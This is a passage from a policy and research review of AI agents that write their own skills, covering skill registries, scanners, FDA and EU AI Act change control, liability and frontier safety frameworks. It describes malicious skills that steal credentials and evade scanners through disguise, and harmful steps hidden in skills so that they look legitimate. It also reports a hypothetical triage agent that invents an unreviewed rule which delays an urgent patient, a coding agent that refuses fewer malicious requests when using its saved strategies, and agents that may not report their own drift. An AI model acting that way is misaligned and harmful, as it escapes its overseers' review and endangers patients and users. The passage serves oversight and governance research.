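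A sandbox is the simplest limit, and researchers use one in most of these experiments. But an agent that deploys websites or answers email has to reach outside it. Each outside connection needs its own rule about what may pass through, so in everyday use a sandbox depends on good permissions.

The case for capping library size is weaker. SafeEvolve allows at most 32 skills. These can form 496 pairs and 4,960 groups of three, about 3% of the number of groups of three that 100 skills can form. In the series that Mao and colleagues describe in detail, agents wrote between 1 and 13 skills, so the cap probably never took effect.

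People also propose caps because agents have trouble choosing from a long list. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) found that GPT-4o and a smaller version picked the right skill more than 90% of the time when choosing from up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time when choosing from 200. Results for newer models vary widely. In *SkillCoach* (2026), one model clearly got worse once there were about 26 irrelevant skills, while another didn't until there were about 194. *Skill-Use* (2026) found that most of the decline came between one skill and ten, with little further change up to 30. The agents seldom chose the wrong skill; more often, they didn't load one.

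The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) reports that better retrieval, such as grouping related skills or searching their full text, can let a library grow larger before accuracy drops. *Graph-of-Skills* (2026) describes a system that tracks which skills depend on each other and still helped with 2,000 skills. It used between 1.1 and 1.4 million tokens per task, compared with 5.8 million when the agent received the whole library. People's ability to check a small library is therefore a better reason for a cap than trouble with retrieval, which doesn't justify any particular size.

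Sheth and colleagues proposed limiting the rate of change through a complexity budget, but there is little direct evidence on such limits. The learning method SkillOpt makes at most four edits per update and keeps them only if its test score rises. In experiments by Mao and colleagues, it led to no harm in the fresh sessions on any of the four agents, according to the main judge. But SkillOpt also keeps everything in one document, so the limit on edits may not be the reason. It was also less useful. By the second judge's count, OpenClaw completed 33% of the ordinary tasks in those sessions with SkillOpt and 68% with AutoSkill.

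*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that new skills first pass tests in a sandbox and then wait in a staging library until a person approves them. It describes this as essential for work in medicine, finance and law. But a reviewer may not notice that a skill is harmful. An AI judge rated how legitimate the harmful steps looked in the unsafe skills that OpenClaw saved, and the average was 3.9 out of 5. A score of 4 means the step would look legitimate to anyone except a reviewer looking for security problems. Nobody has tested whether ordinary users, who would often approve the skills, would notice the harmful steps.

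Rollback is easy if the system records every change, who made it and when. But somebody has to notice the problem and know which version was still good. OpenClaw keeps only ten old copies of a skill, so if the agent revises the skill every day and the user notices a mistake after two weeks, the last good copy may be gone. Restoring the whole library to an earlier version would also remove everything useful the agent had learned since.

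### Shared registries

Many people install skills that strangers wrote. Jiang and colleagues describe a campaign called ClawHavoc, in which nearly 1,200 malicious skills got into a major marketplace and stole passwords and other credentials. Registries therefore have good reason to vet skills before publishing them.

Since most skills are harmless, even a low rate of false alarms creates a lot of work. ClawHub listed 5,128 skills when Wang and colleagues collected their sample. Suppose 51 of them (1%) were harmful. If SkillSentry performed as it did on SkillTrustBench, it would catch 49 of these and wrongly flag about 210 harmless skills. Scanning the full list would take a single computer about a week. Cisco's scanner with a language model would also catch about 49, but wrongly flag more than 2,700.

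A scanner's false alarm rate also depends heavily on which skills it scans. Skill Vetter, a scanner running on OpenClaw, wrongly flagged 3.9% of harmless skills on one benchmark and 49.5% on another. A registry should therefore test a scanner on the registry's own skills before relying on it. Authors may disguise harmful skills. Across four kinds of disguise, Skill Vetter caught at most 22% of the harmful skills, while SkillSentry caught between 76% and 100%.

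Because vetting will miss some skills, Jiang and colleagues also discuss trust tiers, which set a skill's access according to how far the user can trust its source. Users also need their own check, since the people vetting skills for a registry can't know which ones somebody will install together. The checker for combined abilities is fast enough to run at every installation.

A registry's approval applies only to the version it examined. The author may publish an update, and the agent may change its own copy. A Hermes user, for example, could install an approved skill and a month later be running a rewritten version that nobody has checked.

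## Can rules made for finished products govern systems that keep changing?

Regulators have the same problem as a skill registry because they approve the version they examined, and the system may change the next day. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can already approve certain changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them, and the EU's AI Act has a similar provision for systems that keep learning. Both approaches work for changes that somebody can describe in advance, but much less well when an agent invents a method that nobody foresaw.

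### Approving a change before it happens

A manufacturer normally has to go back to the FDA each time it wants to change a device significantly. A predetermined change control plan lets it avoid this. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should contain:

- a description of the planned changes
- the method for developing, testing and introducing them
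- an assessment of their effects

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it approves both, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without applying again. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024), expects this to be especially useful for devices designed to evolve. The FDA's draft guidance covered only machine learning and the final version covers AI in general, but Baumhardt (2025) notes in *Small Change* that the FDA still considers much the same kinds of change suitable.

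The EU's 2024 AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a company can sell a high-risk system, and a new one after any "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change after sale that the provider (roughly, the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name) did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the Act or alter its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43 adds that a change is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and recorded it in the technical documentation.

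Two other articles apply after sale. Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later operation. The customer-service agent that began to favor refunds after one high rating had a similar feedback problem. Article 72 requires providers to collect data on how a system performs throughout its life and check that it still complies.

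These high-risk duties don't apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them, as *The National Law Review* reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). They now start on December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

### An approved agent writes its own rule

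Suppose an emergency department uses an agent to sort arriving patients by urgency. The FDA has approved the agent with a plan that lets the manufacturer retrain its scoring on new hospital records, as long as the agent still identifies at least 95% of urgent patients. The EU AI Act also lists emergency triage as a high-risk use, and the manufacturer described the same retraining in its EU documentation.

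The agent also saves methods of its own. After a few months, it starts to rank patients lower if they return within three days of a visit, because such patients are usually less urgent. Nobody at the company or the hospital came up with this method. Then a patient returns with internal bleeding that doctors missed on the first visit, and waits four hours.

| Change | FDA plan | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
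| The company retrains the scoring as described | No new submission | Not a substantial modification |
| The agent adds its rule about return visits | Outside the plan, so a significant change needs a new submission | A substantial modification if it affects compliance or the intended purpose |

Both laws deal well with the retraining, and they give a usable answer about the new rule once somebody knows it exists. But both are written for a company that decides to change its product and can check the law first. Here the agent made the change overnight, and the company might learn about it only from the patient's complaint.

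To comply, the company would have to stop the agent from using any method outside the described range until a person had reviewed it. The legal rule therefore depends on a kind of technical gate that developers are still testing on skill libraries. The AI Act also leaves a gap for small changes. If each of 100 unplanned methods seems too minor to affect compliance, none requires a new assessment, although together they may have made the agent a very different system. A company could close much of this gap by comparing the whole agent with the version that passed the assessment, rather than with last week's version.

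The company might instead ask for a broader plan that lets the agent use any ranking method that recognizes more than 95% of urgent patients. It isn't clear that the FDA would accept this as a description of planned changes. If it did, the harmful rule could pass. Suppose the test includes 500 urgent patients, of whom 8 are return visits. The approved version recognizes 485 of the 500, or 97%, including all 8. If the agent misses those 8 under the new rule and nothing else changes, it still recognizes 477, or 95.4%.

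A separate minimum for return visits would catch the problem, but nobody thought of return visits when writing the plan, which is why the method is dangerous.

### Who answers for a method nobody wrote

Under the AI Act, the provider is responsible for the system's compliance. The hospital has to follow the instructions for use, assign people to oversee the system, and monitor its operation. Article 25 moves the provider's duties to the hospital if the hospital makes a substantial modification. The article doesn't specify who "makes" a modification when the agent wrote it.

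On the most natural reading, the company remains responsible because it sold an agent that can write methods. The hospital's position would be worse if it had switched on method-writing against the instructions, or had seen and approved the new rule. Making the hospital responsible for everything its agent learned would be hard to defend, since staff can't easily judge how one more saved method will affect thousands of rankings.

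The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) addresses compensation more directly. It treats software as a product, and its introductory text states that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for harm that behavior causes. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. The injured patient could use it, but a business that lost money to an agent's bad refunds could not, because the directive compensates only individuals.

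A manufacturer can generally escape liability under the directive by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That would be hard to prove if the defect were a rule in a text file, which anyone with access could have read. It might be easier if the agent had learned the same behavior in its weights. Courts could discourage companies from choosing the less readable form by refusing to excuse a company for a defect that it made hard to find.

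Whoever is responsible, the patient's lawyers will need to know when the agent wrote the rule and what led to it. The AI Act requires companies and hospitals to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum is too short for a library of methods, because an agent can write a method in January and not cause harm with it until October. Records of a method's origin should be kept for at least as long as the agent can use the method.

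The company that trained the backbone model is further removed. European Commission guidelines from 2025 suggest treating a business that modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Adding text files to a library requires no training, so the library could grow indefinitely without reaching that threshold.

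### When model developers test again

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are frameworks for deciding when to test a model for dangerous abilities. The companies revise these documents often, so the comparison below applies only to the versions named there.

| Framework | What prompts a new evaluation | Growth around an unchanged model |
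|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2 (2024) | A notably more capable model, or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and in drawing out a model's abilities | Counts indirectly, through the six-month limit |
| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | A new frontier model, an agent that substantially advances what AI can do, or a significant change in how people can use an existing model | Counts if OpenAI considers the change significant |
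| Google DeepMind, version 3 (2025) | The first release of a new frontier model, and later versions with meaningful new abilities or materially better performance | Counts only if the company treats it as a change in the model |

OpenAI's wording is the broadest because it covers agents as well as models and mentions significant new features. Anthropic's time limit has the advantage of applying even when nobody has noticed a change. The third version of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, added risk reports every three to six months.

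These triggers mostly depend on developer actions, such as training or releasing a model. If a customer's agent writes 200 skills, the developer has released nothing and may not be able to see them. Developers can partly prepare for this by testing a model with good tools and instructions before release, to estimate what it could do with a well-built skill library.

That estimate covers what an agent could do, but not what it might stop refusing to do. The coding agent that Shao and colleagues tested refused far fewer malicious requests when it used its saved strategies, although the model was unchanged. A developer that had tested only the model without those strategies would have had no reason to test it again.

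### The Singapore Consensus on agents

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, et al., 2026) had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of the leading AI companies. A companion report on agents treats approval as something people have to renew while an agent operates. It isn't binding, but it goes further than the company frameworks in some useful ways.

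For example, the report recommends that agents carry verifiable credentials, and that the organizations using them renew those credentials when "agents or their underlying models change". Under that wording, a new skill could count as a change to the agent even if the underlying model stayed the same. The report also recommends that developers check new information before an agent writes it to long-term memory, and save checkpoints so that people can restore an earlier memory. Something other than the agent has to watch for drift, because an agent that has changed may not report it.

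Some of its other recommendations fit self-extending agents less well. Casper and Mindermann describe growing support for letting agents earn more freedom by performing reliably. But an agent that earned trust in March with 20 skills may have 200 by June, so its good record would come mostly from a small part of the library it now uses. Earned freedom would make more sense if it applied to a particular version and shrank after large changes. China's 2026 guidance on agents, which the report also covers, calls for a central platform where people can look up an agent's declared capabilities. The entry for an agent that keeps inventing methods would quickly go out of date.

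The report lists self-improving agents as an open problem and calls them a "moving target" for risk assessment. It adds that methods for assigning responsibility and pricing insurance are still at an early stage.

### A legal limit on growth

The SAFE AI Act, a proposed US law, would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released it as a discussion draft on December 2, 2026, and Congress has not voted on it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to have a specified level of human oversight. They think these powers would in effect allow the center to ban fully automated AI research.

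Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before anyone, including the companies' own staff, used them. Testing before internal use matters for self-extending systems because companies may keep their least restricted agents in-house. Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would instead rely on independent organizations for testing.

The growth limit's effect on a library would depend on what the center measured. PILOT gained more than 14 points with one model as its library grew. If the limit applied only to the model, the official growth would be zero. A cap of 10 points a year on the whole agent would have stopped PILOT partway. Limiting whole agents fits the rule's purpose better, but it requires testing many more systems, including ones that customers have changed.

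A speed limit also doesn't control whether a system changes for better or worse. The triage agent's harmful rule barely changed its overall score, so no plausible cap on growth would have blocked the rule. The limit is better suited to a system whose general abilities are growing faster than people can test them.

The draft's liability rule would help the patient more, because it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Developers could no longer excuse themselves by saying that nobody chose the method. The parties could still dispute whether the harm came from the model or from a file that someone else's agent had written for it.

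The sponsors promise civil penalties and emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from Jacobs's office about the earlier outline. States could adopt stricter rules. The emergency power would start almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028, shortly before the last of the EU's postponed duties.

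### Approving the process instead of the product

Since nobody can list an agent's future inventions, a regulator could approve its procedure for inventing. The application would describe how the agent proposes a method, which tests the method must pass, what the agent may never do, who can undo a change, and when the whole system must stop. Every method the agent developed under that procedure would then be legal without a separate review.

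If regulators approve the procedure for changing a system, rather than the system itself, one approval can cover thousands of changes instead of going out of date after the first. The company would also have a reason to invest in good tests and records, because its permission to operate would depend partly on them. The FDA's plans already include part of this approach, since the manufacturer has to describe how it will test each change.

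The FDA went further in a pilot program that ran from 2017 to 2022 with nine companies, including Apple and Verily. It tested whether the agency could assess a software developer's general practices and then review its products more lightly. The software was written by people who knew what they were about to release, and the FDA still concluded that it would need new legal authority to regulate this way.

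The strongest reason for doubt is that a regulator can approve a process without anyone knowing what it will produce. Two hospitals could install identical agents and have quite different libraries of methods a year later, because the agents learned from different patients and staff. Drug factory inspectors don't have this problem because they know what the factory is supposed to make.

Licensing doctors is a closer comparison. A medical board approves a person's training without knowing how that person will treat each future patient, and doctors develop their own methods. But boards have long experience of how trained doctors behave, and a doctor can lose a license or be sued. Regulators have no comparable record for self-extending agents, and the penalties would have to fall on the companies behind them.

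Approving a process also means accepting an error rate. Suppose the tests let through one harmful method in every 1,000 saved. If agents in 200 hospitals each save 10 methods a week, they will save about two harmful ones a week. A regulator may accept that if people can find and remove the harmful methods quickly, but it should set the acceptable rate openly. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, the company would need a random sample of about 3,000 saved methods with no harmful ones, and a reliable way to tell which methods are harmful.

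The objection is weaker when a limit outside the agent restricts what any method can do, including methods nobody foresaw. In simulated homes, Zhan and colleagues used a software check that stopped forbidden actions without anyone repairing the faulty skills. The triage company could similarly keep the approved scoring as a floor, so that the agent's own methods could raise a patient's urgency but never lower it. The returning patient would then have kept the original place in line unless the agent moved too many others ahead. The hospital would lose any benefit from methods that correctly identify less urgent patients, and it would need to limit how many people the agent could move up.
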